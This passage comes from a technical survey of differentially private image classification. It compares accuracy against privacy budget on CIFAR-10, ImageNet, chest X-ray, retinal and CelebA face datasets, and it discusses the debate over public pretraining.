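Private networks that learned everything from CIFAR-10 did worse. In *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh cite 66.2% accuracy at ε = 7.53 as the best such result by 2020. They beat it with ScatterNet, which uses a much older kind of image processing. It passes each photograph through a fixed series of wavelet filters that respond to edges and textures at eight angles. The output changes little when the image shifts or rotates slightly. Because the filters are fixed, they use none of the privacy budget.

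At ε = 3, a linear classifier on ScatterNet features scored 67.0%, and a small neural network on the same features scored 69.3%. The best network trained on raw pixels scored 59.2%. Without DP, the linear classifier scored 71.1%, so DP lowered its accuracy by only about four points. The linear classifier was much easier to tune than the pixel-trained network, and even its worst settings did slightly better than that network's best.

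Having fewer parameters, and therefore receiving less noise, does not seem to explain the linear classifier's advantage. It had 155,000 parameters, compared with 551,000 for the pixel-trained network, but when Tramèr and Boneh shrank the network to 168,000, its accuracy hardly changed. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the ScatterNet classifier was more accurate than the pixel-trained network despite having more parameters.

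They found that learning speed explained the difference better. Noise forces DP-SGD to use a low learning rate, about a tenth of the best rate without noise. At that low rate, adding noise made little difference to the training curves of either model. The pixel-trained network learned slowly even without noise, and the privacy budget ran out before it had learned enough. The ScatterNet classifier learned quickly even in small steps, because the filters had already extracted much of the useful information from the images.

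More data can also make up for slow learning, because each image is then used in a smaller share of the steps, so training can run for more steps at the same σ and ε. Tramèr and Boneh added up to 500,000 similar photographs to the private training set and kept ε at 3. The network trained on pixels needed about ten times as many images to overtake the model trained on ScatterNet features. The privacy guarantee is slightly weaker than stated, because a model trained on CIFAR-10 labelled the extra images. A company with millions of users might collect ten times as much data, but a hospital studying a rare disease usually can't.

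Tramèr and Boneh also repeated the original approach of using features learned from CIFAR-100. They reached 80.0% at ε = 2, compared with 67% for Abadi's team, and attribute most of the improvement to a better network trained on the public images. Features from a network trained on ImageNet photographs without their labels raised accuracy at ε = 2 to 92.7%, compared with 95% without DP.

### Five changes that added 29 points

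De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, returned to learning from the private pixels alone. They used a standard 40-layer network, a Wide-ResNet, that exceeds 95% on CIFAR-10 without DP. They set aside 5,000 training images for validation, trained on the other 45,000 at ε = 8, and made five changes one after another:

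| Network and training | Validation accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No normalisation, batch of 256 | 50.8% | – |
| + group normalisation | 66.3% | 15.5 |
| + batch of 4,096 | 70.0% | 3.7 |
| + weight standardisation | 71.2% | 1.2 |
| + 16 augmentations per image | 78.4% | 7.2 |
| + parameter averaging | 79.7% | 1.3 |

The biggest gain came from replacing batch normalisation, which DP-SGD can't use, with group normalisation. Both keep the numbers passing through a deep network from growing or shrinking out of control, but group normalisation works within a single image, so DP-SGD can still compute and clip each image's gradient on its own. It divides the image's internal features into groups, 16 in this case, and rescales each group separately.

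Larger batches helped by reducing the noise in the average gradient. Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor (2026) measured this on a 16-layer Wide-ResNet at ε = 4 in *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale*. Increasing the batch size from 256 to 4,096 raised the σ needed from 0.88 to 2.49, but the noise was divided by a batch 16 times larger, so its length in the average gradient fell from 5.71 to 1.01.

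They report that the ratio of signal to noise rose from 0.06 to 1.75 over the same range. The figure of 1.75 is probably too high. For a network with nearly three million parameters, their noise figures imply a clipping length of about 1. The average of the clipped gradients can't be longer than that, yet they report a signal of 1.76. They may have measured the signal before clipping. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, the reported ratio reached only 0.20 at the larger batch size.

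Large batches improve accuracy but require more computation. With a batch size of 4,096, De and colleagues got the best accuracy on the 16-layer network using σ ≈ 3 and about 2,500 steps, or well over 200 passes through the training images. For large batches, the best number of steps stayed roughly constant, so doubling the batch size doubled the computation.

Weight standardisation gives the weights that feed each unit in a convolutional layer a mean of zero and a fixed spread. Like group normalisation, it keeps the network's internal signals in a workable range. It uses only the weights, so it doesn't mix information from different images. De and colleagues found it most useful with large batches.

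The change to data augmentation was more original. Augmentation shows the network randomly cropped or mirrored versions of a photograph, so that it learns to ignore such differences. The usual method, one random version each time an image comes up, lowered accuracy under DP. De and colleagues suggest that it makes the gradients more variable, so that the network needs more steps than the budget allows. They instead computed gradients for K versions of the same image, averaged them, and clipped the average:

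$$\bar g_i=\operatorname{clip}_C\!\left(\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K} g_{i,j}\right).$$

Here gᵢ,ⱼ is the gradient from version j of image i. Averaging the gradients removes much of the variation due to a particular crop and keeps what the versions have in common. Averaging before clipping also limits each photograph's effect on the sum to C, so the extra versions require more computation but don't weaken the privacy guarantee. Clipping each version separately and adding them all to the sum would let one photograph change the sum by up to KC, which would require K times as much noise.

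Parameter averaging reduces noise that has already entered the model. DP-SGD makes the parameters fluctuate from step to step, and a running average weighted towards recent steps cancels some of that fluctuation. Averaging is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee either.

Together, the five changes cut the gap to the network's non-private accuracy from about 44 points to about 15, with ε unchanged. This two-thirds reduction overstates the contribution of technique because the starting point was a 40-layer network with no normalisation, which few people would train. Starting from the second row of the table, the other four changes added 13.4 points and closed a little under half of the remaining gap.

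The gains also depend on the model. Mokhtari and colleagues applied the same sequence of changes to a small network on ScatterNet features, again on CIFAR-10 but at ε = 3. Normalisation raised its accuracy from 55.2% to 68.3%. The later changes brought it to 69.2% at best, and parameter averaging lowered it to 68.1%. Augmentation may have helped so little because ScatterNet features are already insensitive to small shifts, which is much of what a network learns from random crops. The same changes gave mixed results on medical images.

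### Test accuracy and network size

De and colleagues then trained on all 50,000 images with a batch size of 16,384 and 32 versions of each image. They reached 81.4% test accuracy at ε = 8, and another group soon raised this to 82.5% by adding another kind of normalisation. At ε = 1, however, their best accuracy was 56.8%, compared with 60.3% for ScatterNet features, and the deep network overtook ScatterNet only at about ε = 3. A stricter privacy budget allows fewer useful training steps, which favours a model that starts with good features. With a looser budget, the deep network can take enough useful steps to overtake ScatterNet, whose accuracy is limited to about 71%.

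The 40-layer network beat the 16-layer one at every ε from 2 upwards. This contradicts the view, common at the time, that DP-SGD needs small networks because the length of the noise grows with the number of parameters. Measurements by Shanmugam and colleagues suggest a reason. In a typical convolutional layer, the gradient lay mostly in about six directions, while the noise spread over hundreds. Most of the noise therefore lies in directions with little signal, so its total length may overstate the harm it does.

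Each of these ε values counts the privacy loss from only one training run. Tramèr and Boneh tried many combinations of settings on the private images, as did De's team. Each trial also reveals a little about the data, so a full account would give a somewhat higher ε.

### ImageNet with and without pretraining

Most differential privacy researchers avoided ImageNet until 2022. Google Research's *Applying Differential Privacy to Large Scale Image Classification* (2022) attributes this to slow DP-SGD software and to models that were often too inaccurate to use. Google's first results were 6.9% accuracy at ε = 13.2.

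De and colleagues applied the methods they had developed on CIFAR-10 to ImageNet and reached 32.4% accuracy at ε = 8. The type of 50-layer network they used scores about 76% without DP, so the loss was about 44 points. Some of that loss may reflect limited tuning, since they could run only a few trials. But ImageNet is also harder to learn privately. Even in a batch of 16,384, an average ImageNet class has only about 16 images, whereas a CIFAR-10 class has about 400 in a batch of 4,096. Fewer images therefore reinforce what distinguishes each class.

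Public pretraining removed almost all of this loss. De and colleagues took a larger network that had learned from JFT-4B, Google's internal collection of four billion labelled images, and trained only its last layer on ImageNet with DP:

| ε | Accuracy on ImageNet | Utility loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 88.5% | – |
| 8 | 86.7% | 1.8 |
| 1 | 84.4% | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 83.8% | 4.7 |
| 0.1 | 77.6% | 10.9 |

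The baseline is the same pretrained network, fine-tuned on ImageNet without DP. Even at ε = 0.1, the pretrained model was more than twice as accurate as the one trained from scratch at ε = 8.

Training only the last layer also saves computation. The rest of the network never changes, so its output for each photograph needs computing only once. This made it practical to use a batch of 262,144 photographs, about a fifth of ImageNet, which kept the noise in the average small.

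Even after pretraining on ImageNet, stronger privacy reduced accuracy more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. When ε was lowered from 8 to 1, accuracy fell from 96.7% to 94.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.8% to 70.3% on CIFAR-100. The two datasets have the same number of training images, but CIFAR-100 has 500 per class and CIFAR-10 has 5,000. At ε = 1, CIFAR-100 accuracy was higher when only the last layer was trainable, while at ε = 2 and above, training every layer worked better.

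### Results since 2022

Newer methods have improved accuracy at small ε, but many fall short of the 2022 results at ε = 8. *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?*, for example, restricts training to part of the gradient, much as Hu and colleagues did in federated learning. The table compares CIFAR-10 accuracies:

| Source | Public data | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh, ScatterNet | None | 60.3% | 69.3% | – |
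| De and colleagues, from scratch | None | 56.8% | 70.7% | 81.4% |
| *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026) | None | 64.4% | 71.1% | 72.8% |
| De and colleagues, fine-tuned | ImageNet | 94.7% | – | 96.7% |

A large reported improvement can therefore reflect a weak baseline. *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature* (2025) raised CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 8 from 64% to 69.9% by using public images to make the noise at different steps partly cancel. Shanmugam and colleagues gained 20.9 points over ordinary DP-SGD in one network by reshaping the noisy gradient, but their best CIFAR-10 result at ε = 4 was 50.3%, compared with 73.5% for De's team. Their method might still improve a stronger training recipe, but these results don't show whether it would.

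Mokhtari and colleagues maintain a public leaderboard to make such comparisons easier. It sorts results by dataset, ε and public data, and records which privacy accountant produced the ε. The leaderboard is incomplete. Its top entries for training from scratch at ε = 8 are still the 81.4% on CIFAR-10 and 32.4% on ImageNet from 2022, but Mokhtari's own paper credits the best CIFAR-10 result without public data to *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* (2023), whose method begins by training on synthetic images from random processes instead of real photographs.

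The best private accuracy on ImageNet from scratch has also improved, though sources disagree on the current record. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022, later updated) gives it as 39.39% at ε = 8, slightly above an earlier 39.2%. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) still gives 39.2%, while Shanmugam and colleagues credit DiSK, a different method, with the record but don't give its accuracy. The known figures are all far below the 86.7% that the best non-private models reach when trained only on ImageNet.

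With public data, *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* (2025) reports a new best result on CIFAR-10. The method trains a two-layer network on synthetic data that imitate a pretrained model's embeddings of the private images. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.17% accuracy at ε = 4 without pretraining. Its method protects only the images and leaves the labels public, so this figure isn't comparable with the others.

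### The dispute over public pretraining

Tramèr and colleagues argue that results with pretraining are weak evidence of how well private learning works. They point out that every CIFAR-10 class also appears in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet can recognise a cat or an aeroplane before it sees any private image. They find JFT an even odder choice of public data, because it is available only inside Google, while anyone may download the "private" ImageNet. De and colleagues removed near-copies of ImageNet photographs from JFT, which guards against testing the model on images it has already seen, but the two collections still contain the same kinds of picture.

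Models that use no private data support the objection. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, classifies 96.2% of CIFAR-10 correctly without any training on that dataset. This gives the CIFAR-10 images perfect privacy (ε = 0), and the accuracy is only half a point below that of De's fine-tuned network at ε = 8. On ImageNet, another such model reaches 85.7%, one point below De's result at ε = 8. The models differ, so these gaps don't measure exactly what the private images contributed. But if private images add little to a model's accuracy, clipping and noise can remove only that small gain. A small utility loss in this setting is therefore weak evidence that the loss would be small on a task that public images don't cover.

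Their other main objection is that a DP guarantee for fine-tuning does not protect anyone in the public pretraining set, whose data the model may memorise and reveal. ImageNet includes photographs of children and nudity, and other web collections include material that people never meant to publish. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that can complete a real man's phone number because he included it in a document that ended up online. A company could fine-tune GPT-2 at ε = 0.1, call the result private, and still expose his number. They worry that such cases would make people distrust DP even where it covers all the data, as in a census.

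Tramèr and colleagues reject two possible answers to their objection. The first is that the guarantee is still true for the data it covers, and that companies only need to explain which data those are. They argue that people already find DP hard to understand without two classes of data. The second is that the harm came from putting the information online. They argue that a model can spread information far beyond the few people who would have found the original page. Their objection is strongest against calling the whole model "private". It doesn't undermine the guarantee for a hospital's patients, whose records receive the same protection whether or not the network started from public photographs.

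The case that pretraining is useless for sensitive tasks has weakened. In their updated paper, Tramèr and colleagues cite later work in which pretrained networks came close to the best non-private results on chest X-rays, which look nothing like most web photographs. That work did not compare pretraining with private training from scratch, so it could not show how much pretraining had helped. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) makes that comparison. With ε at most 1, a network pretrained on ImageNet scored 67.2% on CheXpert, while one trained from scratch scored 52.9%.

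Pretraining also doesn't have to use photographs of people. Tramèr and colleagues recommend studying pretraining on carefully selected data, or on data whose owners have agreed to this use. The model behind the 2023 CIFAR-10 result was pretrained on synthetic images generated by random processes, which contain neither personal information nor examples of the private classes.

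## Medical images of chests and retinas

Most research on private image classifiers uses photographs of animals, vehicles and everyday objects, which are rarely sensitive. Mokhtari and colleagues designed their benchmark to test whether progress on these photographs carries over to medical images. The CheXpert dataset has 224,316 chest X-rays from 64,540 patients, and each X-ray can have several of five labels, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. The EyePACS dataset has 35,126 training photographs of retinas, each with a single grade from 0 (no diabetic eye disease) to 4 (severe disease).

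The benchmark fixes ε at 1, 3, 5 or 8, because there is no obvious way to rank 90% accuracy at ε = 1 against 95% at ε = 2. It also separates results for models that use no public data, models pretrained on ImageNet, and models pretrained on huge collections of captioned web images. The privacy guarantee covers individual examples rather than patients, although CheXpert has about 3.5 X-rays per patient.

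### Retinal photographs

The best private model on EyePACS was a Wide-ResNet that had learned from ImageNet photographs. Mokhtari and colleagues then trained all its layers on the retinal images with DP. The table gives its AUC and its losses against two baselines:

| | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 69.34% | 79.21% | 80.78% | 83.61% |
| Points below the same network without DP | 14.3 | 4.4 | 2.8 | – |
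| Points below the best non-private result, 95.1% | 25.8 | 15.9 | 14.3 | 11.5 |

Part of the 11.5-point gap that remains without DP comes from comparing two different tasks. The 95.1% comes from *Reproduction study using public data* (Voets, Møllersen and Bongo, 2019), where networks only had to decide whether a retina showed at least moderate disease, while the benchmark requires networks to assign one of five grades. The study also used about 45,700 training images and averaged the predictions of ten networks. The bottom row therefore probably overstates what a hospital would lose by requiring DP.

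The middle row could understate the accuracy lost to privacy, since a better non-private network might exist for the five-grade task. The Wide-ResNet learned its features from photographs only 32 pixels wide, and signs of eye disease can be tiny. Voets and colleagues suspected that even their 299-pixel images were too small to show some of these signs.

EyePACS also needs more noise than CheXpert. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, give a rough formula that rearranges to

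$$\sigma\approx\frac{B\sqrt T}{\varepsilon N},$$

where B is the batch size, T the number of steps and N the number of training images. Mokhtari and colleagues used 20 passes through the data and batches of 1,024 for every model, so T = 20N/B and σ is proportional to 1/√N. EyePACS has less than a sixth as many images as CheXpert, so it needs a σ about 2.5 times as large for the same ε. It also allows only about 690 steps, compared with about 4,400, which leaves less time for the noise to cancel.

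### Chest X-rays

The same kinds of model behaved quite differently on the two datasets. The table gives AUC at ε = 8 and without DP:

| Model | Public images | EyePACS, ε = 8 | EyePACS, no DP | CheXpert, ε = 8 | CheXpert, no DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, all layers trained | None | 57.65% | 61.97% | 78.68% | 87.31% |
| Small network on ScatterNet features | None | 67.37% | 69.28% | 79.68% | 80.65% |
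| Wide-ResNet, last layer trained | ImageNet | 69.10% | 73.21% | 75.52% | 75.91% |
| Small network on CLIP features | Two billion web images | 72.30% | 73.36% | 82.27% | 82.28% |
| Wide-ResNet, all layers trained | ImageNet | 80.78% | 83.61% | 82.62% | 87.62% |

On retinal images, the Wide-ResNet needed pretraining even without DP, and pretraining added almost 22 points. On chest X-rays, pretraining added only 0.3 points without DP but 3.9 points at ε = 8. CheXpert has enough images to train the network almost as well from scratch as with pretraining, but not when DP adds noise.

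On CheXpert, as on CIFAR-10, fixed features outperformed full training when privacy was stricter. At ε = 1, the small network trained on CLIP features scored 80.63%, while the fully trained Wide-ResNet scored 78.46%.

Berrada and colleagues did much better with an NFNet, a type of network designed to work without batch normalisation. They pretrained it on 14 million everyday photographs. On CheXpert, it scored 89.24% at ε = 8 and 86.34% at ε = 1, compared with 89.97% without DP. Even at ε = 1, it beat every private result in the table. On MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,000 chest X-rays, the same approach scored 79.53% at ε = 8 and 76.40% at ε = 1, compared with 81.14% without DP. Pretraining on photographs can therefore work well for X-rays. The benchmark's lower scores are probably due more to its networks and training settings than to any limit imposed by privacy.

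### Do the photograph techniques still help?

Mokhtari and colleagues also tried the five changes from De's team on the medical images, dropping any that didn't help before trying the next. These are the AUCs for the small network on ScatterNet features at ε = 3:

| Change | CheXpert | EyePACS |
|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 79.15% | 57.10% |
| Best normalisation | 80.99% | 66.35% |
| Batch of 4,096 instead of 1,024 | 81.54% | 66.24% |
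| Weight standardisation | 82.11% | 65.81% |
| Several versions of each image | 81.41% | 65.69% |
| Parameter averaging | 82.24% | 66.65% |

Normalisation was the most reliable change, helping every CLIP-based model on EyePACS and most of them on CheXpert. The best kind of normalisation varied, but rescaling the inputs by their average and spread across the training set tended to work best where gradients were very large before clipping. Those statistics come from private images, so they need added noise too.

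Larger batches helped five of the seven models on CheXpert but lowered most scores on EyePACS. Mokhtari and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of training steps, because 20 passes through EyePACS with a batch size of 4,096 give only about 170 steps. When they allowed more passes, larger batches helped the ScatterNet model on EyePACS.

Training on several randomly cropped and mirrored versions of each image mostly helped on CheXpert, though often by only one or two tenths of a point, and mostly hurt on EyePACS. Cropping and mirroring suit everyday photographs better than medical images. A mirrored chest X-ray shows the heart on the wrong side, and a crop can remove a small sign of disease at the edge of a retina. Mokhtari and colleagues suggest trying image changes designed for each dataset. Parameter averaging raised or lowered most scores by less than a quarter of a point.

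Mokhtari and colleagues tested the techniques only in a limited way, on small classifiers using fixed features, with 20 passes and at most eight versions of each image. De's team had used them on deep networks that learned from pixels, with well over 200 passes and 16 versions of each image. Berrada and colleagues credit their results on medical images and photographs to four things, in order of importance: a network that trains well without batch normalisation, very large batches, careful tuning of σ, and parameter averaging. Most of the techniques used for photographs can therefore work on X-rays, given a suitable network and enough computation.

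The benchmark's direct comparisons with CIFAR-10 need care because its metrics differ. For CLIP-based models on CIFAR-10, the tables give unlabelled pairs of numbers, such as 99.75 and 94.57. The first is almost certainly AUC and the second accuracy, because a ten-class model with 94.57% accuracy can easily have an AUC of 99.75%, while 99.75% accuracy with an AUC of 94.57% is very unlikely.

The paper's text nonetheless gives 99.75% as the "accuracy" of a CLIP model that had not been trained on CIFAR-10. If that figure is also an AUC, it can be compared with the same model's 59.11% on CheXpert and 50.73% on EyePACS, the latter close to guessing. The model had learned to recognise frogs and lorries from web images, but had learned almost nothing about grading retinas.

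At ε = 1, the Wide-ResNet has an accuracy of 94.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, so it gets 94% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Its results on CheXpert and EyePACS are AUCs, for which guessing would score 0.5. At the same ε, it gets 57% of the way on CheXpert and 39% on EyePACS.

### Pretraining on X-rays instead of photographs

*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* tests how much closely related public images help. The experiments use one network of 49.5 million parameters and five chest X-ray datasets. The table shows AUC on CheXpert and on VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese dataset with only 12,000 training images:

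| Pretraining images | CheXpert, no DP | CheXpert, ε ≤ 1 | VinDr-CXR, no DP | VinDr-CXR, ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.8% | 67.2% | 88.5% | 59.4% |
| 1.7 billion web images, without labels | 83.0% | 68.9% | 90.2% | 77.9% |
| MIMIC-CXR X-rays | 83.5% | 78.0% | 94.3% | 90.5% |
| MIMIC-CXR X-rays, with DP | 82.0% | 72.9% | 87.2% | 85.4% |

These CheXpert scores aren't comparable with those of Mokhtari's team, because two of the five labels differ. In the table, pretraining on X-rays instead of ImageNet adds 1.7 points on CheXpert without DP and 10.8 points at ε ≤ 1. On the much smaller VinDr-CXR, it adds 5.8 points without DP and 31.1 at ε ≤ 1. A network pretrained on X-rays has less to learn from the private images, so noise does less harm.

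However, the X-ray models had other advantages. They had already learned to predict the five labels in the test, so they began as working classifiers, while the ImageNet models had to learn the labels despite the noise added in private training. The X-ray models also used half the learning rate of the other models during private training. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of the images themselves.

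Training every parameter also caused part of the ImageNet models' drop in score. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained network and trains small matrices added to it, so the noise affects far fewer parameters. Across CheXpert and VinDr-CXR, LoRA raised the private ImageNet models' scores by ten points on average and the X-ray models' scores by 2.6 points, though the X-ray models still scored higher. With LoRA, the X-ray model scored 81.0% on CheXpert at ε ≤ 1, only 2.5 points below full training without DP.

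The objection of Tramèr and colleagues applies more strongly to pretraining on X-rays, because the "public" images belong to patients. One answer, shown in the last row of the table, is to pretrain with DP. This gave each MIMIC-CXR image a guarantee of ε = 7.93 and still beat both kinds of photograph pretraining on these two datasets at ε ≤ 1.

DP can reduce accuracy more for some patients than the average score shows. Across the five datasets, AUC in the worst-scoring age or sex group fell by 17.7 points with ImageNet pretraining and by 5.9 with X-ray pretraining. That group was usually patients aged 70 or over. Berrada and colleagues found that DP did not systematically widen the gaps between groups in their more accurate models.

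### Other kinds of medical image

Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, reviewed 74 studies and found losses from almost nothing to 26 points of accuracy. These are some of their image results:

| Images | No DP | Stricter budget | Looser budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT | 99.5% | – | 97.4% (ε = 8) |
| Brain MRI, complex-valued network | 90.1% | 81.6% (ε = 1) | 90% (ε = 10) |
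| Brain MRI, InceptionV3 network | 88% | – | 78% (ε = 5.6) |
| Close-up photographs of skin | 69.1% | 43% (ε = 3) | 61% (ε = 10) |
| Microscope images of tissue | 82% | 81% (ε = 2.9) | 78% (ε = 10) |

This table can't be used to rank image types, because the networks, dataset sizes and tasks all differ. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (2025), the review's preprint, lists the task behind the strong CT result as detecting a contrast agent, a substance that makes blood vessels stand out on a scan. That is much easier than diagnosing a skin disease. Even the two brain MRI studies differ by about ten points at fairly loose privacy budgets. The review's text describes MRI losses at about ε = 10 as "modest", which is true of only one of the two studies.

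The tissue result is odd because accuracy was lower with the looser privacy budget, and less noise should not make a model worse on average. But a larger ε can also come from longer training at the same noise level, and accuracy can vary by a few points between runs. The review does not report that variation. It also reports that many studies leave out δ, the clipping length or the privacy accountant, so readers often can't tell whether two results with the same ε offer the same protection.

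*Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues, 2024) compares a classifier trained on 153,502 chest X-rays with one trained to detect pancreatic cancer on 975 abdominal CT scans. At ε of about 8, the X-ray model lost 2.4 points of AUC, from 89.7% to 87.4%, while the CT model fell only from 99.7% to 99.3%. At ε = 0.29, where the noise is stronger, the CT model lost 12.9 points and the X-ray model 6.6. The CT task was easy enough that mild noise had little effect, but strong noise did more damage because there were so few scans. The CT model also had no pretraining, whereas the X-ray model was pretrained on MIMIC-CXR.

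Within the X-ray dataset, the loss also varied by diagnosis. At ε = 7.89, the model lost 3.8 points on congestion but only 1.6 on fluid around the right lung. Diagnoses that were harder without DP tended to lose more, though the correlation was moderate (0.44) and based on only eight diagnoses. The loss had almost no correlation with the number of examples (0.06).

The CT guarantee is weaker than it looks from ε alone, because Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues set δ to 0.001, which is about one divided by the number of training scans, when it should be well below that.

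## Faces labelled with many attributes

CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. Each photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels for attributes such as Smiling, Eyeglasses, Wavy Hair and Bald. Because every photograph has all 40 labels, researchers can compare how much DP lowers accuracy on each of the 40 tasks while keeping the images, the network and the privacy budget fixed. They can also check whether DP lowers accuracy more for some kinds of people than for others.

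The privacy guarantees in this section cover single photographs rather than people, although the average celebrity appears in about 20.

### Losses on individual attributes

Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Clipping*, trained one network of 2.5 million parameters to predict all 40 attributes, without pretraining. With standard clipping, average accuracy fell from 90.30% without DP to 87.52% at ε = 8 and 86.81% at ε = 3. Their method rescales every gradient to nearly the same length, which removes the need to choose a clipping length. Its accuracy was slightly higher, at 87.58% for ε = 8 and 87.05% for ε = 3.

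The average loss of 3.5 points at ε = 3 hides large differences between attributes. These are some of the results with standard clipping:

| Attribute | No DP | ε = 8 | ε = 3 | Loss at ε = 3 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavy Hair | 79.15% | 73.58% | 70.30% | 8.9 |
| Brown Hair | 87.79% | 83.74% | 80.13% | 7.7 |
| Wearing Earrings | 87.56% | 82.29% | 80.53% | 7.0 |
| Mouth Slightly Open | 93.07% | 87.84% | 86.20% | 6.9 |
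| Black Hair | 88.55% | 83.33% | 81.92% | 6.6 |
| Eyeglasses | 99.39% | 98.32% | 97.06% | 2.3 |
| Bald | 98.58% | 98.04% | 97.84% | 0.7 |
| Mustache | 96.74% | 96.08% | 96.05% | 0.7 |

The averages come from several training runs, but the results for individual attributes come from only one, so small differences between them mean little. On Big Nose, for example, accuracy with standard clipping was 78.01% at ε = 3 and 76.69% at ε = 8, even though ε = 8 requires less noise.

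### Rare attributes and the score for always answering "no"

Only about 2.2% of CelebA's faces are labelled Bald, so a model that always answered "no" would be about 97.8% accurate on this attribute. The private model scored 97.84% at ε = 3, so although Bald seems to be one of the attributes that DP affects least, the model may have learned little about recognising it.

In a test set of 20,000 photographs, about 440 would show bald people, so always answering "no" would cause about 440 mistakes. The private model would make about 430 mistakes and the non-private model about 280. DP lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, but it removed nearly all of the non-private model's advantage over always answering "no".

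The results of Bu and colleagues suggest that the same thing happened on other attributes. They also trained a separate network for each attribute at ε = 8, once with standard clipping and once with their own method. On seven attributes, the two networks had exactly the same accuracy to two decimal places. This is very unlikely unless both gave the same answer for every photograph, which for these uncommon attributes would be "no". If so, the shared score is what a model gets by always answering "no", and it can serve as a baseline for the network that predicts all 40 attributes:

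| Attribute | Probable score for always "no" | Joint network, ε = 3 | Joint network, ε = 8 | Joint network, no DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustache | 96.13% | 96.05% | 96.08% | 96.74% |
| Double Chin | 95.43% | 95.19% | 95.50% | 96.09% |
| Chubby | 94.70% | 94.72% | 94.54% | 95.56% |
| Receding Hairline | 91.51% | 91.53% | 91.75% | 92.87% |
| Wearing Necklace | 86.21% | 84.59% | 85.93% | 86.61% |
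| Narrow Eyes | 85.13% | 84.90% | 85.14% | 86.98% |
| Straight Hair | 79.01% | 76.20% | 78.78% | 80.66% |

At ε = 3, the joint network scored below this baseline on five of the seven attributes and only 0.02 points above it on the other two. It may still have learned something about these attributes. A model that correctly identifies some moustaches but wrongly reports the same number on other faces has the same accuracy as one that reports none. AUC would distinguish between the two models, but Bu and colleagues report only accuracy.

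A rare attribute does not always disappear in this way. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) reports that 7% of CelebA faces have glasses, so always answering "no" would score about 93%. The joint network beat that, reaching 97.06% at ε = 3, but DP still raised its error rate from 0.6% to 2.9%.

### One model for 40 attributes or 40 separate models

Separate networks scored higher than the joint network. Bu and colleagues write that separate networks averaged 91.63% at ε = 8 with their clipping method, but the 40 results in their table average 89.25%. The lower figure is more plausible, since 91.63% would be higher than the joint network's score without any privacy. Using the lower figure reduces the advantage of separate training from four points to 1.7.

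The largest gains were on some of the attributes that had lost the most accuracy. Training separately raised accuracy from 73.19% to 78.83% on Wavy Hair, from 82.20% to 87.50% on Wearing Earrings, and from 88.48% to 92.74% on Mouth Slightly Open. All three results were within 0.4 percentage points of the joint network's accuracy without DP.

One likely reason is that the joint network's 40 attributes share a single clipped gradient. Joint training adds up the errors on all the attributes, computes one gradient for each photograph, and clips it to length C. If each attribute contributes a gradient of the same length, and all 40 point in unrelated directions, each attribute's part has a length of at most C/√40, or about 0.16C, after clipping. A separate network can use the full length C for its one attribute. The noise is the same in both cases, so the signal for each attribute could be up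 to six times stronger in separate training. Related attributes share some of their gradient, which makes the real difference smaller.

The other reason is that the separate networks had far more privacy budget in total. Every photograph went into the training of all 40, and anyone who sees them all can combine what each reveals. Simple composition gives a total ε of 40 × 8 = 320. A tighter calculation still gives a very high total. Dziedzic, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2022), in *Private Multi-Winner Voting for Machine Learning*, use the rule that privacy losses add up across releases when they are measured in Rényi DP, a form of DP that many accountants use internally. For Gaussian noise, Bu and colleagues describe the loss by a number μ, which grows with the square root of the number of equal releases. They convert it to ε by

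$$\varepsilon=\mu^2+\mu\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

With their δ of 5 × 10⁻⁶, ε = 8 for one network corresponds to μ ≈ 1.3. For 40 networks, μ is √40 times as large, about 8.1, and the total ε is about 106. Keeping the total ε at 8 would limit each network to μ ≈ 0.2, or ε ≈ 1.

A fair comparison would therefore be between the joint network at ε = 8 and 40 separate networks at about ε = 1 each, which Bu and colleagues did not test. The joint network's ε needs no adjustment because its guarantee already covers a photograph together with all its labels. Someone who needs only one attribute can train one network for that attribute and use the whole privacy budget on it.

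Dziedzic and colleagues studied the same choice in a different method, in which many models vote on each label and only the noisy result is released. They prove that handling the labels one by one is best when the labels are unrelated, and find that a joint vote does better when they are strongly correlated. Some CelebA labels, such as Heavy Makeup and Wearing Lipstick, are clearly strongly correlated.

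Bu and colleagues' two tables for individual attributes differ in one result. For the joint network with standard clipping at ε = 8, accuracy on Male is 93.32% in one and 95.53% in the other. The first is probably right, because the second is almost identical to the 95.54% they report elsewhere for networks trained only on Male and may be a copying mistake.

### Skin colour, gender and age

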